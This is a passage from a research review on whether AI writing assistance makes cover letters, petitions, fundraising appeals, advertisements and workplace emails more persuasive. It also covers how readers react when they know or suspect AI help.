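| Motivation | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Closing | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | −0.12 to 0.45 | 0.53 |

The clear gains were in the introduction and the closing, which are much the same in most letters. Recruiters seemed to care most about motivation and clarity, but neither clearly improved. The effects on clarity may have cancelled out, because ChatGPT cut language errors from about twelve per letter to fewer than eight but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

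This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The gain for the closing was only 0.13 standard deviations larger than the gain for motivation, and each estimate has a margin of error of more than 0.2. The closing was also linked to interview ratings nearly as strongly as clarity was, though that link is less certain.

The table can also be used to predict the opposite result. If both columns use the same standardised marks, multiplying each gain by its link and adding the five products gives about 0.44, which corresponds to 56% higher odds of a better interview rating. The experiment's estimate was 28% higher odds, with a confidence interval from about a quarter lower to more than double. So the letters may have improved the students' chances by a useful amount without the experiment detecting it.

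In their conversations with ChatGPT, the students did ask for help with the personal parts. About 73% asked it to write or improve the section on motivation, slightly more than asked about the introduction. But the researchers counted requests, not how much the students revealed about themselves. A student could paste in a paragraph about admiring the company's innovative culture and ask for a better one without telling the model anything that sets her apart. 85% used ChatGPT to find out about the company, but any other applicant could get the same information.

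The model was ChatGPT 3.5, the best free version at the time, and current models write much better. A newer model might avoid the longer words and generate more useful questions, but it still wouldn't have access to a particular student's reasons for wanting to work at a bank.

### When recruiters knew about the AI

In November 2024, the same researchers asked 401 recruiters from Britain and other European countries to grade letters online. Each recruiter read five letters from a pool of twelve, all for the same job. Students with ChatGPT wrote six of the twelve, and students without it wrote the other six. Each set of six had two weak, two average and two strong letters, based on their grades in the first experiment.

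Some recruiters heard nothing about AI. Others learned that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters and had to guess which ones. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The rest learned which letters ChatGPT had helped with. They gave about the same overall grades as the recruiters who heard nothing, but they were more willing to interview the students who had written without ChatGPT.

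The biggest differences were among the strong letters. Recruiters who didn't know AI had been used graded the assisted letters 0.48 standard deviations lower than the unassisted ones, and those who knew which letters were assisted graded them 0.44 lower. Since the gap was about the same either way, it probably came from the letters themselves.

The comparison involves only two assisted and two unassisted letters, so one dull letter could account for much of the gap. The assisted letters did worst on their closings (0.69 lower), the part ChatGPT had improved most in the first experiment. ChatGPT might make good letters worse, but I suspect the gap reflects the particular letters in the pool more than any general effect of AI help.

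### Apologies, thanks and negotiations

Few experiments on personal messages compare how recipients respond to assisted and unassisted text, and there seem to be none on condolences. Experiments on apologies and thanks more often show all participants the same message and vary only what they are told about its author, as in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) and *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025). These experiments test how people react to the idea of AI help, but not whether that help improves the message.

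Other studies vary the help but ask the writers about the result. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compared two kinds of AI help with gratitude writing and measured the effects on the writers. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people who had answered posts online rated how effective and authentic their own replies were. A randomised trial reviewed in *Human 2.0?* found that AI suggestions made replies to people seeking emotional support more empathetic, especially when the writer had struggled to show empathy, but this doesn't mean that those people felt better supported.

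*AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026), a study of online negotiation, is an exception. In two experiments with 1,532 people, a writing assistant advised some writers to sound more positive and others to sound more negative. Another 408 people then read original and revised messages. The revisions changed the tone, how readers saw the sender and how willing they were to make concessions.

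AI advice can therefore change how a recipient responds to a message, but whether that helps depends on the tone it recommends and what the writer wants. Earlier research on negotiation suggests that a friendly tone makes a better impression, while anger can win larger concessions. A tenant who wants both a lower rent and a good relationship with the landlord may have to prioritize one. The assistant changed only the tone, so the study provides little evidence about messages that rely on shared history.

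### Personal appeals for money

Charity appeals offer a better outcome measure, because researchers can count donations. In *AI helps until you say it does*, an experiment by Niu, Wang and colleagues, fundraising letters increased donations by similar amounts whether a person wrote them, AI wrote them, or one wrote them and the other edited them, as long as readers did not learn about the AI. But a charity's letter can draw on public facts about its cause, so a model may need little private information to write one.

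A crowdfunding appeal for a relative's medical bills is more personal, and the evidence on such appeals conflicts. Xiang and Ye (2025), in *Impact of Introducing an AI Writing Assistant in Charitable Crowdfunding*, found that fundraising got worse on a leading platform after it introduced an AI writing tool. As with the Change.org petitions, the cause could be the text, or who starts appeals and how hard they promote them.

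GoFundMe (2026), by contrast, reports that appeals created with its own AI coach get more early donations, and the company expects them to bring in an additional $125 million in a year. GoFundMe does not explain how it allowed for differences between people who use the coach and people who don't. The coach also suggests whom to contact and reminds people to follow up, which could raise money even if the wording made no difference.

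### Facts that the writer left out

The quality of a model's draft can depend heavily on what the writer tells it. Suppose a resident types only "write a petition for a safer crossing on Mill Road". The model replies with a page saying that road safety matters, that children and older people are at risk, and that the council should act quickly. All of this is true of thousands of crossings, and it gives the council nothing specific to do.

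Now suppose that the resident adds what she has seen. The road is 14 metres wide, and cars get a green light ten seconds after the pedestrian signal starts. Her six-year-old walks about a metre a second, so he is still four metres from the kerb when the cars can move. The county engineer can change the timing. The model can now write:

"We ask the county engineer to give pedestrians five more seconds at the Mill Road crossing. A six-year-old is still four metres from the kerb when the lights turn green for cars."

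The second draft is better because it has a fact that neighbours can check and a request that one official can grant. The model could write both drafts equally well, so the weakness of the first is not evidence that the model handles local facts badly. But the resident could have written those two sentences herself. To measure what the AI adds, a study would have to compare a petition she wrote herself with one the model wrote from the same facts.

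The complaint experiments came close to doing this, since ChatGPT's edits kept the facts. The small gains they found favour the supporters' reply, at least for complaints, where the facts are mostly dates, charges and phone calls.

A study of small businesses on GoFundMe also suggests that content matters more than polish. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Unlock Crowdfunding Success for Small Businesses*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed 11,274 appeals from 2020 to find which features were associated with receiving any donations. They then had GPT-4 rewrite appeals to thank donors, explain why the need was urgent and mention a matching grant. GoFundMe would add $500 to any small business appeal that raised at least $500, but only 9% of the appeals mentioned this grant.

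In a test with 16 appeals and 263 people, 83% preferred the version with the three additions to the original. Only 61% preferred a version that GPT-4 had made equally long without adding any information. Nobody had to donate, so these figures overstate how much giving would change. Still, the gap suggests that most of the benefit came from the added information.

But the researchers had to work out what was missing, and most writers don't have that kind of help. Some of the missing facts are also known only to the writer. Appeals that mentioned rent or employees were four to five percentage points more likely to receive a donation, but a model can't truthfully write that the money will pay two waiters unless the owner says so. If someone asks it to explain the urgency and gives no reason, it may invent one.

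#### Tools that ask or look things up

A tool could ask the writer for the facts. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, built one for answering formal emails. It reads the incoming email, asks the user short questions about each point that needs an answer, and drafts a reply from the answers. Users worked faster and with less effort than when they wrote their own instructions for the model, but the replies were no better.

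The controlled experiment had only 12 people and the field study only 8, so they could have missed even a fairly large improvement. The questions also came from the incoming email, so they covered what its sender wanted to know. Someone starting a petition has no such email, and needs questions like "What have you seen there yourself?" and "Who can change it?" The second question might have helped users of Change.org's tool, since the share of petitions that named a decision-maker fell by half after its launch.

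A tool can also collect the facts without asking the writer, as Freelancer.com's AI Bid Writer does from the job post and the worker's profile. Cui and colleagues estimate that it raised callbacks, while the Tilburg and Utrecht students saw no clear gain in interview ratings. This contrast would fit with missing facts being the problem, but both results are too uncertain for it to provide much evidence.

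### What happens to the facts a model receives

Supplying the details may not be enough if the model then edits them out. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, such as spoken memories and Reddit posts. All three models used longer words, a more varied vocabulary and fewer first-person pronouns. The rewrites also described events less as they happened and more in retrospect, with fewer words such as "because" and more abstract words.

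Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller but did not reverse them. The instruction worked well to stop the models from adding flourishes, but less well to stop them from removing contractions and first-person words.

In the crossing example, a rewrite of this kind might turn "my son is still four metres from the kerb" into "the current timing leaves vulnerable pedestrians exposed". The new sentence is accurate, but the reader can no longer picture the boy or check the distance. Most rewrites were probably milder, because the stories stayed close to the originals in overall meaning on a computer measure of similarity. But such a measure can easily miss the loss of one telling detail.

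van Nuenen measured the language and did not ask readers what they thought of it. Some evidence suggests that they would notice. *To believe or not to believe?*, a study of GoFundMe appeals, reports that AI-rewritten versions were more emotionally expressive but seemed too polished and less authentic. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read emotional posts before and after AI models had passed them along a chain of about a hundred retellings. Ratings of how genuine the posts were fell from 6.0 to 4.7 for an intense post and from 5.3 to 3.7 for a milder one. A real letter goes through the model once or a few times, so the loss should be much smaller.

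Writers may not put the lost details back, because someone who is satisfied with a draft has little reason to keep working on it. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model felt that the essay was less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who had written without one.

Revision by someone who knows the situation might help. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* is a small study in which 30 healthcare professionals rated the empathy of written explanations about end-of-life care. AI drafts revised by a physician scored 4 or more in an estimated 85% of cases, compared with 43% for texts by physicians alone and 42% for unrevised AI drafts. The scenarios were invented, so the physicians were probably adding professional judgement rather than facts about a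 family they knew. Relatives reading about their own father might also respond differently from hospital staff.

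## How the help is given and who receives it

A resident who has all the facts about a dangerous crossing can ask a model to write her petition, or she can write it herself and ask the model what a councillor would object to. Researchers have tested both arrangements and several in between, on writers ranging from students to professionals. Their results could conflict because the tools give writers different roles or because the writers differ in skill.

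### Ghostwriter or critic

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, varied both how the help was given and who received it. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements in one of three ways: without AI, with a language model as a "ghostwriter" that wrote the copy, or with the model as a "sounding board" that commented on the person's own copy. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on major social media platforms and counted clicks, a behavioural outcome.

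The model's comments helped non-experts enough to close the gap with experts. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit, and experts who used it did worse than experts who wrote without AI.

Chen and Chan attribute the damage to anchoring, in which the first version people see limits what they consider afterward. An expert who starts from the model's advertisement adjusts it instead of looking for a better idea. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026), a paper on creative work with AI that discusses the experiment, adds that people with a ghostwriter revised their drafts less and that their advertisements were the most alike. The non-experts who received comments wrote advertisements closer in meaning to the experts' work.

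The experts may have lost clicks for a simpler reason: the model wrote worse advertisements than they did, so keeping most of its draft would hurt their results even without anchoring. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and the cause affects whether a better model would help. If weak drafts caused the harm, a better model would remove it, but if anchoring did, experts might keep producing similar advertisements.

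Trials of sales emails suggest that starting from a model's draft need not make an email much less effective. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes field trials in which some of a company's customers received an email by its own writers, some received one by AI, and others received an AI draft edited by a person. All three kinds brought in far more profit than sending no email, and their profits were generally indistinguishable. In two of the trials, the AI was a custom model trained on five years of the company's best emails, which may have made its drafts less generic. In another, the researchers used Claude with only a simple prompt.

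The ranking of roles seems to reverse for pictures. According to NYU Stern, New York University's business school, visual advertisements that AI created from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts, while using AI to modify the experts' advertisements brought no significant gain. The researchers attribute this to the existing design, which restricts what the AI can do. The result may not apply to text, because a letter is easier to change than a finished picture, but it is a reason not to assume that AI is always most useful as a critic.

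### Guided help, free prompting and rewriting

*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, the 2026 study of replies to online posts, compared three kinds of AI help with the same task. Its 550 participants each answered two posts that cast doubt on vaccines, one built on statistics and one on a personal story. One group used a guided assistant with ready-made functions, like the AI menus in a word processor. A second group used an open chat and had to think of their own requests. A third wrote a draft before the AI could rework it, and a control group wrote without AI.

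The participants then rated their own replies on scales from 1 to 7. They judged how effective the reply was, whether it had their tone, and whether it expressed what they really thought:

| Form of help | Effectiveness | Authentic tone | Authentic thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | 6.28 | 6.35 |
| Guided co-writing | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.24 |
| Unguided co-writing | 5.98 | 5.83 | 5.91 |
| Rewriting a draft | 6.16 | 5.74 | 6.18 |

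Every form of help made writers think their reply was more effective and sounded less like them. None of the differences between the three forms was statistically significant. Only the open chat clearly lowered the rating for authentic thoughts compared with writing alone, perhaps because writers can easily request a complete reply before deciding what to say.

These are the writers' opinions of their own work. Someone who has just used a tool to improve a reply may assume that it did, and a longer reply with more facts can seem stronger to its writer than to a worried parent. The replies written with AI were more informative and used more sophisticated vocabulary, which a reader might find either convincing or condescending.

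Writers' sense of their own tone is also a poor guide to how much an AI tool has changed their text. In this study, writers felt they lost as much of their authentic tone when they used AI to rewrite a finished draft as when they wrote with it from the start. But Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions changed only about half as much when AI reworked a full paragraph as when it drafted from bullet points.

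### An AI partner in place of a human one

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, the largest field test of advertisements made with AI, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 Americans with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a screen and a chat window. Except for submitting the finished advertisement, the agent could do everything a person could, including writing and editing the text, choosing or generating a picture, and sending messages.

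Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't measure augmentation. It shows what happens when AI takes the place of a second person.

People with an AI partner made 50% more advertisements per worker than people with a human partner, and edited the text 73% less often. They left 58% of the text work to the AI, whereas human partners split it evenly. A separate group of 1,168 raters scored the 11,024 advertisements on seven-point scales. They rated the text by human–AI pairs 0.32 points higher than the text by human pairs, and the pictures 0.14 points lower. They were equally likely to say they would click on advertisements from either kind of pair.

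Ju and Aral then ran nearly 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Click rates did not differ significantly between the two kinds of pair. The estimated rate was 1% lower for human–AI pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% lower to 4% higher.

Each additional point in the text rating was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher, so the 0.32-point advantage of the human–AI pairs should have brought them about 1% more clicks, or 14 more per million views at the average rate of roughly 1,400. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), a companion study, reports a stronger link, with 7.0% more clicks for each standard deviation of rated text quality.

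Ju and Aral attribute the similar results to better text and worse pictures cancelling each other out. Their own estimates don't support this for clicks, because picture ratings had almost no connection with click rates. A more likely reason is that a 1% gain is far too small for the experiment to detect. The similar results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from better text, but they rule out a large advantage for the human–AI pairs.

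Advertisements made by one person and an AI drew about as many clicks as those made by two people, and each worker produced more of them. That might satisfy a marketing manager, but someone with only one petition to write gets little from the extra output.

Ju and Aral also examined how people worked with the agent. Those who left more of the work to it got better text, but their advertisements were more alike. Those who sent a larger share of messages about the task, and fewer friendly ones, also got better text, but the difference was tiny. The estimate appears to refer to the share of all messages. If so, a share 10 percentage points higher went with a text rating only 0.03 points higher. People chose how to work with the agent, so neither pattern shows that changing the approach would change the result.

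### A weaker tool in a second language

The form of help also depends on which features a writer uses. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a disappointing experience with an AI writing tool in one language puts people off using it in another. Thirty-two bilingual people in writing-related jobs each wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, a conservation charity, one in English and one in Spanish. Half wrote the English one first. The best advertisements earned a bonus.

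The assistant could draft text on request, suggest the next few words of a sentence, or rewrite a passage in one of six styles, such as a personal story about what happens if nobody donates. It ran on a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model that followed instructions less well in Spanish than in English.

The 16 people who began with English used the drafting feature 28 times for their English advertisements. Those who began with Spanish used it only 10 times for their English advertisements, although the English tool was identical. Their English text was also less similar to the AI's output. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people judge an assistant as a whole rather than separately in each language.

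The numbers are small enough that one or two enthusiasts could make a large difference. People who started with Spanish used the drafting feature little in both languages, while those who started with English used it more in both. Their first impressions of the feature may have lasted, or the English-first group may have happened to include more people who like drafting with AI. Writers could also have translated their first advertisement instead of asking for a new draft, but that wouldn't explain why the English-first group kept using the feature in Spanish.

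To see whether these differences affected giving, Biswas and colleagues gave 720 other people £1.50 each to divide between themselves and the charity. Each person first read either the charity's own mission statement or an advertisement written by a person with the assistant, by a person without it or by the model alone.

Average donations did not differ between the groups. Readers gave 72p on average, including those who gave nothing. Each group had 80 people, so if individual gifts had a standard deviation of about 50p, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about plus or minus 15p. The test could have missed a difference of a tenth of the average donation or more.

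The one result that stood out was that 25 of the 80 people who read English advertisements written without AI gave nothing, compared with 13 of those who read the mission statement. Biswas and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that unaided writers may be less effective. It is weak support for AI help, because it compares the unaided advertisements with the mission statement rather than with the AI-assisted advertisements, and one such difference could easily arise by chance among so many groups.

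The mission statement raised about as much as the advertisements did, though nobody wrote it to compete with them. Most readers had probably decided whether to give to wildlife, or to strangers' causes in general, before they read anything. When the text has so little effect on donations, an experiment can't show which form of help produces the best text.

### From writing to judging

The tools also change what a writer does from moment to moment. In traditional accounts of writing, people search their memory for something to say, put it into words, write it down and then assess it. Bhat and colleagues studied how this sequence changes when an assistant offers the next few words. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 people, each of whom watched a replay of their own session.

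The participants wrote about whether social media is good or bad for society. When they stopped typing for about two seconds, a suggestion appeared at the cursor. Writers would normally use that pause to think of their next point, but the participants read the suggestion and decided whether to accept it, often before finishing their own thought. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

Agreeing with a point is easier than coming up with one, and a writer can agree with a point that isn't the best she could make. The resident defending her library might see the suggestion "Libraries help children learn to read." She agrees, accepts it and builds the next sentence on it. If she had thought for another ten seconds, she might have remembered the homework club. Her text can therefore leave out facts that only she knows, even though the tool would have let her type them.

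The session records fit this account. Writers were much more likely to include a topic in the finished essay if they had seen suggestions about it, even after Bhat and colleagues allowed for text the writers had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the model based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, and so would often have suggested a topic the writer was about to raise. The researchers had also instructed the assistant to take sides, which makes its influence easier to see but probably larger than that of an ordinary tool.

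#### Accepting a revision

AI revision can change what a text expresses even when the writer worked out what to say and finished a draft before asking for help. In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer asked people to write a message that gave an opinion, then showed them a GPT-4 version that was either more positive or more negative. The suggestions substantially influenced what people ended up saying. Writers accepted the more positive versions more readily than the more negative ones, and those who had started with a negative opinion resisted less.

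People who write complaints start with a negative opinion. Someone who types "You charged me twice and ignored three letters" may accept the suggestion "I would appreciate your help with a duplicate charge", which is more polite but leaves out the ignored letters. Whether that helps depends on the reader. The complaint experiments didn't test this, because ChatGPT's edits in them kept the facts.

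#### Changing how people use the tool

People can learn to use a model less passively. *Harnessing Abundance* describes three studies by Luan and colleagues (2025) in which people developed ideas with AI over several rounds. Without guidance, people increasingly asked for lists of ideas and did little with them, and the joint work did not become more creative. When the researchers told people to exchange criticism with the AI and refine particular ideas, the work became more creative from round to round.

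These tasks did not involve persuasion, but they do suggest that a role is partly a habit, which the same person can change without changing tools. In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, people seemed to get into the habit of delegating as they worked. The AI's share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher in the minutes after someone praised its work than in the minutes before.

### Ownership and promotion

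If a tool leaves writers with little to do, they may care less about what happens to the text. Corpus and colleagues offered this as one possible reason why Change.org's tool did not increase signatures. No experiment covered here has measured whether people who wrote less of a text promote it less. The available evidence is about how writers feel and what they say they would do.

*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 379 people wrote a short argumentative essay or story. Each person could take $3 to write alone or a randomly chosen sum between $1.50 and $4.50 to write with ChatGPT. Some were offered a version that only polished their sentences, and others were offered one that wrote the first draft and revised it on request.

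People were willing to give up $0.85 on average, over a quarter of the $3 fee, to have ChatGPT write the draft. They valued drafting more than polishing, and people with less confidence in their writing valued help more. Both kinds of help saved time and made people more confident. But with drafting, people were less satisfied with the result and less willing to take responsibility for problems such as false information.

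The writers chose whether to use AI, so those who used it were not a random group. The random payments reduce this problem but do not remove it. A high offer leads some people who would normally write alone to use AI, but people who already wanted help are still more common in the assisted group.

People who feel less responsible for a petition might be less willing to show it to neighbours, but those who think the text is better may also be keener to share it. In the counterspeech study, writers were more willing to post a reply if they rated it as more effective, and slightly more willing if they felt it reflected their thoughts. AI help raised writers' ratings of effectiveness but tended to lower their sense that the reply reflected their thoughts.

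*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* reports no significant difference in willingness to post between writers with and without AI, but this doesn't rule out a small increase. Willingness to post was about a third of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation increase in a reply's perceived effectiveness. Guided help raised perceived effectiveness by 0.46 standard deviations, so if the link is causal, willingness should have risen by about 0.15 standard deviations. With fewer than 140 writers in each group, the study could easily have missed an increase that small.

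The result also doesn't show what happens with petitions, since promoting one can take weeks of asking people for favours, while posting a comment from an anonymous account takes one click. In addition, the researchers chose the posts that participants answered.

Outside experiments, people who write less of a petition themselves could also promote it less for reasons unrelated to ownership. People who care little about a cause are likely to leave more of the writing to the model and to do less for the petition afterwards. A platform would then find that lightly edited petitions get fewer signatures, even if using the tool didn't change how hard anyone campaigned. The same problem affects the link between editing time and job offers on Freelancer.com.

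### Do weaker writers gain most?

The claim that AI mainly helps weaker writers goes back to an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) on mid-level professional writing tasks. As Ju and Aral summarise it, AI cut the time people needed by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, with larger gains for less skilled workers. Noy and Zhang measured speed and quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether weaker writers became more persuasive.

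Simple arithmetic explains why such a pattern is common. Suppose that the finished text is a blend of what the model would write and what the person would write:

gain = model's share × (quality of the model's text − quality of the person's text)

If the model writes at level 6 on a ten-point scale and supplies 80% of the text, a weak writer at level 4 gains 1.6 points, while a strong writer at level 7 loses 0.8. The table shows how the gain or loss changes with the model's share and quality.

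| | Weak writer (4) | Strong writer (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Model at level 6, writes 80% | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Model at level 6, writes 20% | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Model at level 8, writes 80% | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| Model at level 8, writes 20% | +0.8 | +0.2 |

In this example, the writer's skill determines whether the model's text is an improvement, and the tool's role determines how much of that difference ends up in the final text, so the effect of each depends on the other. The weak writer gains more in every row, but a strong writer loses only when the model writes worse than they do.

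The experts in the experiment by Chen and Chan fit the first row, but the non-experts don't. Ghostwriting brought the non-experts no significant benefit, though it should have helped them considerably if the model wrote better advertisements than they did. Perhaps it didn't write better ones. The model could still have given useful comments, because it is often easier to notice that an advertisement has no clear offer than to think of a good offer. The blend leaves out comments and anything the writer learns from them.

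#### Results that agree

Several later studies of the text itself agree with Noy and Zhang. Among the Dutch students, ChatGPT improved the weakest letters more than the average letter. On Freelancer.com, tailoring improved most for the workers with the most generic letters. Röttger and colleagues also found larger changes where the person's own writing was weaker.

Some of this may come from the scales, because a letter that already scores 6.5 out of 7 has almost no room to improve. Even equal help would therefore seem to favour weak writers. The Dutch result also compares the weakest letters in one group with the weakest in the other, and these may not come from similar students. If ChatGPT helped some weak students greatly and harmed a few average ones, the lowest scorers in the two groups would be different kinds of students.

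#### Results that disagree

The claim that AI writing assistance makes text more persuasive has less support when studies measure what readers do. For example, Change.org's AI writing tool did not seem to help petitioners whose first petition had drawn no comments.

A larger improvement in the text can bring a smaller reward when readers choose only the best. Suppose an employer interviews everyone whose letter scores at least 7. If AI help raises one applicant's letter from 4 to 6 and another's from 6.5 to 7, only the second applicant gets an interview. Weaker writers can benefit more where the standard is low, as with a complaint that only has to be clear enough for a bank to process.

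Skilled people can also gain more when AI takes over a different part of the job. *Harnessing Abundance* describes a field experiment by Jia and colleagues (2024) at a telemarketing company, where AI made first contact and passed serious customers on to human agents. On average, agents answered questions more creatively, and sales rose. The best agents gained most because they could spend their time on difficult conversations and knew enough to improvise. Weaker agents found the same run of demanding customers stressful.

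The AI wasn't helping the agents write, and it didn't improve what they said, but writers and AI could divide the work in a similar way. If a model only finds the relevant regulation or lists the likely objections, the writer still has to make the argument, and an experienced campaigner may get more out of that material than a beginner would. A tool that produces a finished letter takes almost no skill to use, so it should make different writers' results more similar.

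Skill at using AI may also matter separately from skill at writing. Freeman Magazine, published by Tulane University's business school, reports that in a study by Shuhua Sun, AI made employees' ideas more novel and practical. The employees who gained most planned their approach, checked how it was going and adjusted it. The study concerned workplace creativity, but someone who accepts a model's first draft of a petition skips these same steps.

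Among the writers from non-English-speaking countries in Cowgill and colleagues' study, AI helped experts more than non-experts. A person can know a great deal about education but struggle to explain it in English. If AI fixes the English, that person is both a weak writer who gained a lot and an expert who gained more than the novices did. In such cases, whether the weakest gain most depends on whether "weakest" refers to the prose or to what the writer has to say.

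## What readers do when they know or suspect AI help

Most of the results in favour of AI help come from readers who didn't know about it. In the trust game by Röttger and colleagues, for example, readers gave more money to AI-assisted writers without knowing about the help.

Readers may see a label on a text, guess that AI helped, or come to distrust all polished writing. What matters to a writer is how many more readers suspect the assisted text than would suspect the text the writer would have produced alone:

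net gain = improvement in the text − penalty × (share who suspect the assisted text − share who suspect the unassisted text)

Suppose AI help makes a petition 2 points more persuasive, but thinking AI was involved makes a reader 5 points harder to persuade.

| Situation | Suspect assisted text | Suspect unassisted text | Net gain from AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of AI | 0% | 0% | +2.0 |
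| Assisted text carries a label | 100% | 0% | −3.0 |
| Readers guess | 50% | 20% | +0.5 |
| Readers distrust everything polished | 90% | 90% | +2.0 |

In the last row, AI help is still worth 2 points, but every petition loses 4.5 points, including those that people wrote alone.

Readers may be less persuaded by text they know or suspect was written with AI help because they think the writer made little effort, doesn't mean the words or hasn't checked the facts. Suppose a councillor thinks there is an even chance that the lights at the Mill Road crossing change too early. She believes that a resident would petition about a real fault 90% of the time and an imaginary one 10% of the time. A petition then raises her estimate to 90% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1)). If she suspects that a model may have invented the detail, she might raise the 10% to 30%, and the same petition then raises her estimate only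 to 75% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)).

She could also go to the crossing with a stopwatch, and she would get the same result whoever wrote the petition. A label may therefore do little harm to an argument that readers can check or follow for themselves.

### What readers think of the text and its writer

In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked 786 Americans to rate essays and stories from one to five stars. The pieces came from the study in which Li and colleagues measured how much people would pay for ChatGPT's help. About half the raters learned whether ChatGPT had drafted each piece, only edited it or played no part.

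Raters gave both essays and stories lower ratings when they learned that ChatGPT had written the draft. For essays, the drop was 0.32 stars among raters who were confident in their own writing and 0.23 among the rest. Learning that ChatGPT had only edited the text lowered the ratings of stories but had no clear effect on those of essays. Raters also disagreed more about an AI-drafted essay when they knew how the writer had produced it.

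Those figures show the penalty for disclosure but not any improvement from AI help. The AI-drafted pieces scored higher than the unassisted ones before disclosure, and Li and colleagues note that the pieces may have kept some of that lead afterward. However, the writers had chosen whether to use AI, so the lead may partly reflect differences between the writers. The model was GPT-3.5, and the raters judged the quality of the essays, not whether the essays had changed their minds.

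Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, gave 261 Japanese readers texts with six purposes, such as persuading, keeping in touch with someone or describing facts. GPT-4o had written every text, but the researchers told readers that AI had generated or edited anywhere from 0% to 100% of it. Readers rated the writer before and after being told this.

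The more of a text readers believed came from AI, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable they found the writer. Trust fell most for personal messages such as thank-you letters, by about a third of a point more per question, on a seven-point scale, than for factual descriptions. Writers of persuasive texts lost about as much trust as writers of factual ones, but their competence ratings fell less.

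The persuasive texts included a campaign speech and a letter of apology, which readers may judge very differently. One reader who learned that AI had contributed 10% of an apology wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere". But 183 of the 929 substantive comments described the AI's role as appropriate or only supportive, and about two-thirds of those came from readers who had been shown that AI contributed less than 50% of the text.

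Readers formed an impression before they learned about the AI, so the experiment is more like a writer being found out than a writer disclosing AI use from the start. Nakano and colleagues also asked only about the writer, and readers can think less of a writer without thinking less of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a paper on research summaries, cites earlier work in which people trusted the quality of a text equally with and without an AI label, but thought the writer was less qualified and had made less effort when the text was labelled.

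### Emails marked as edited by ChatGPT

The closest test of how labelling writing as AI-assisted affects persuasion is an experiment on workplace email, reported in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*. Karabelnicoff and Madsen recruited 308 professionals from Britain, the United States and Canada, and analysed the answers of 232 after excluding people who failed attention checks, left answers incomplete or were completely certain at the start. Each participant read four exchanges in which one employee of an imaginary marketing agency gave another advice. Before and after reading, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the recipient was to follow the advice.

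For half of the participants, every email ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". People had written all the emails, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label. The researchers also varied whether the sender was helpful and knowledgeable, and whether the advice was based on evidence or only on opinion.

| Difference between emails | Effect on belief change (points) |
|---|---|
| With the ChatGPT label, compared with no label | −7.2 |
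| Reliable sender, compared with unreliable | +20.9 |
| Strong argument, compared with weak | +18.7 |

The reported statistics suggest that the label lowered scores by about 3 to 11 points. The drop was similar for reliable and unreliable senders, and for strong and weak arguments, though the experiment could have missed differences of around 5 points. A reliable sender with the label therefore still scored about 14 points higher than an unreliable one without it.

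Karabelnicoff and Madsen set the sender's reliability themselves and found that it mattered as much with the label as without it, but they didn't measure whether the label made the sender seem less credible. Participants also predicted what someone else would do, and they may have expected a colleague to mind the AI more than they did themselves.

### Labels on policy messages

Experiments on political messages have found much less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a short message by GPT-4o on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay athletes. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, some that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about its author.

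Support rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. These differences were not statistically significant, and the labels did not clearly affect how accurate readers thought the message was. But the message persuaded older readers less with the AI label than with the human one.

About 95% of readers who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31% of those who saw no label thought that AI had written the message. The estimated effect of adding the label was +0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96). That interval includes a loss of 1.7 points, which would be small compared with the message's 9-point effect but would cancel the average gain of 1.41 points that Röttger and colleagues found for AI-assisted paragraphs. The experiment shows that labelled AI text can persuade, but it can't show that the advantage of AI help remains when the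 text is labelled.

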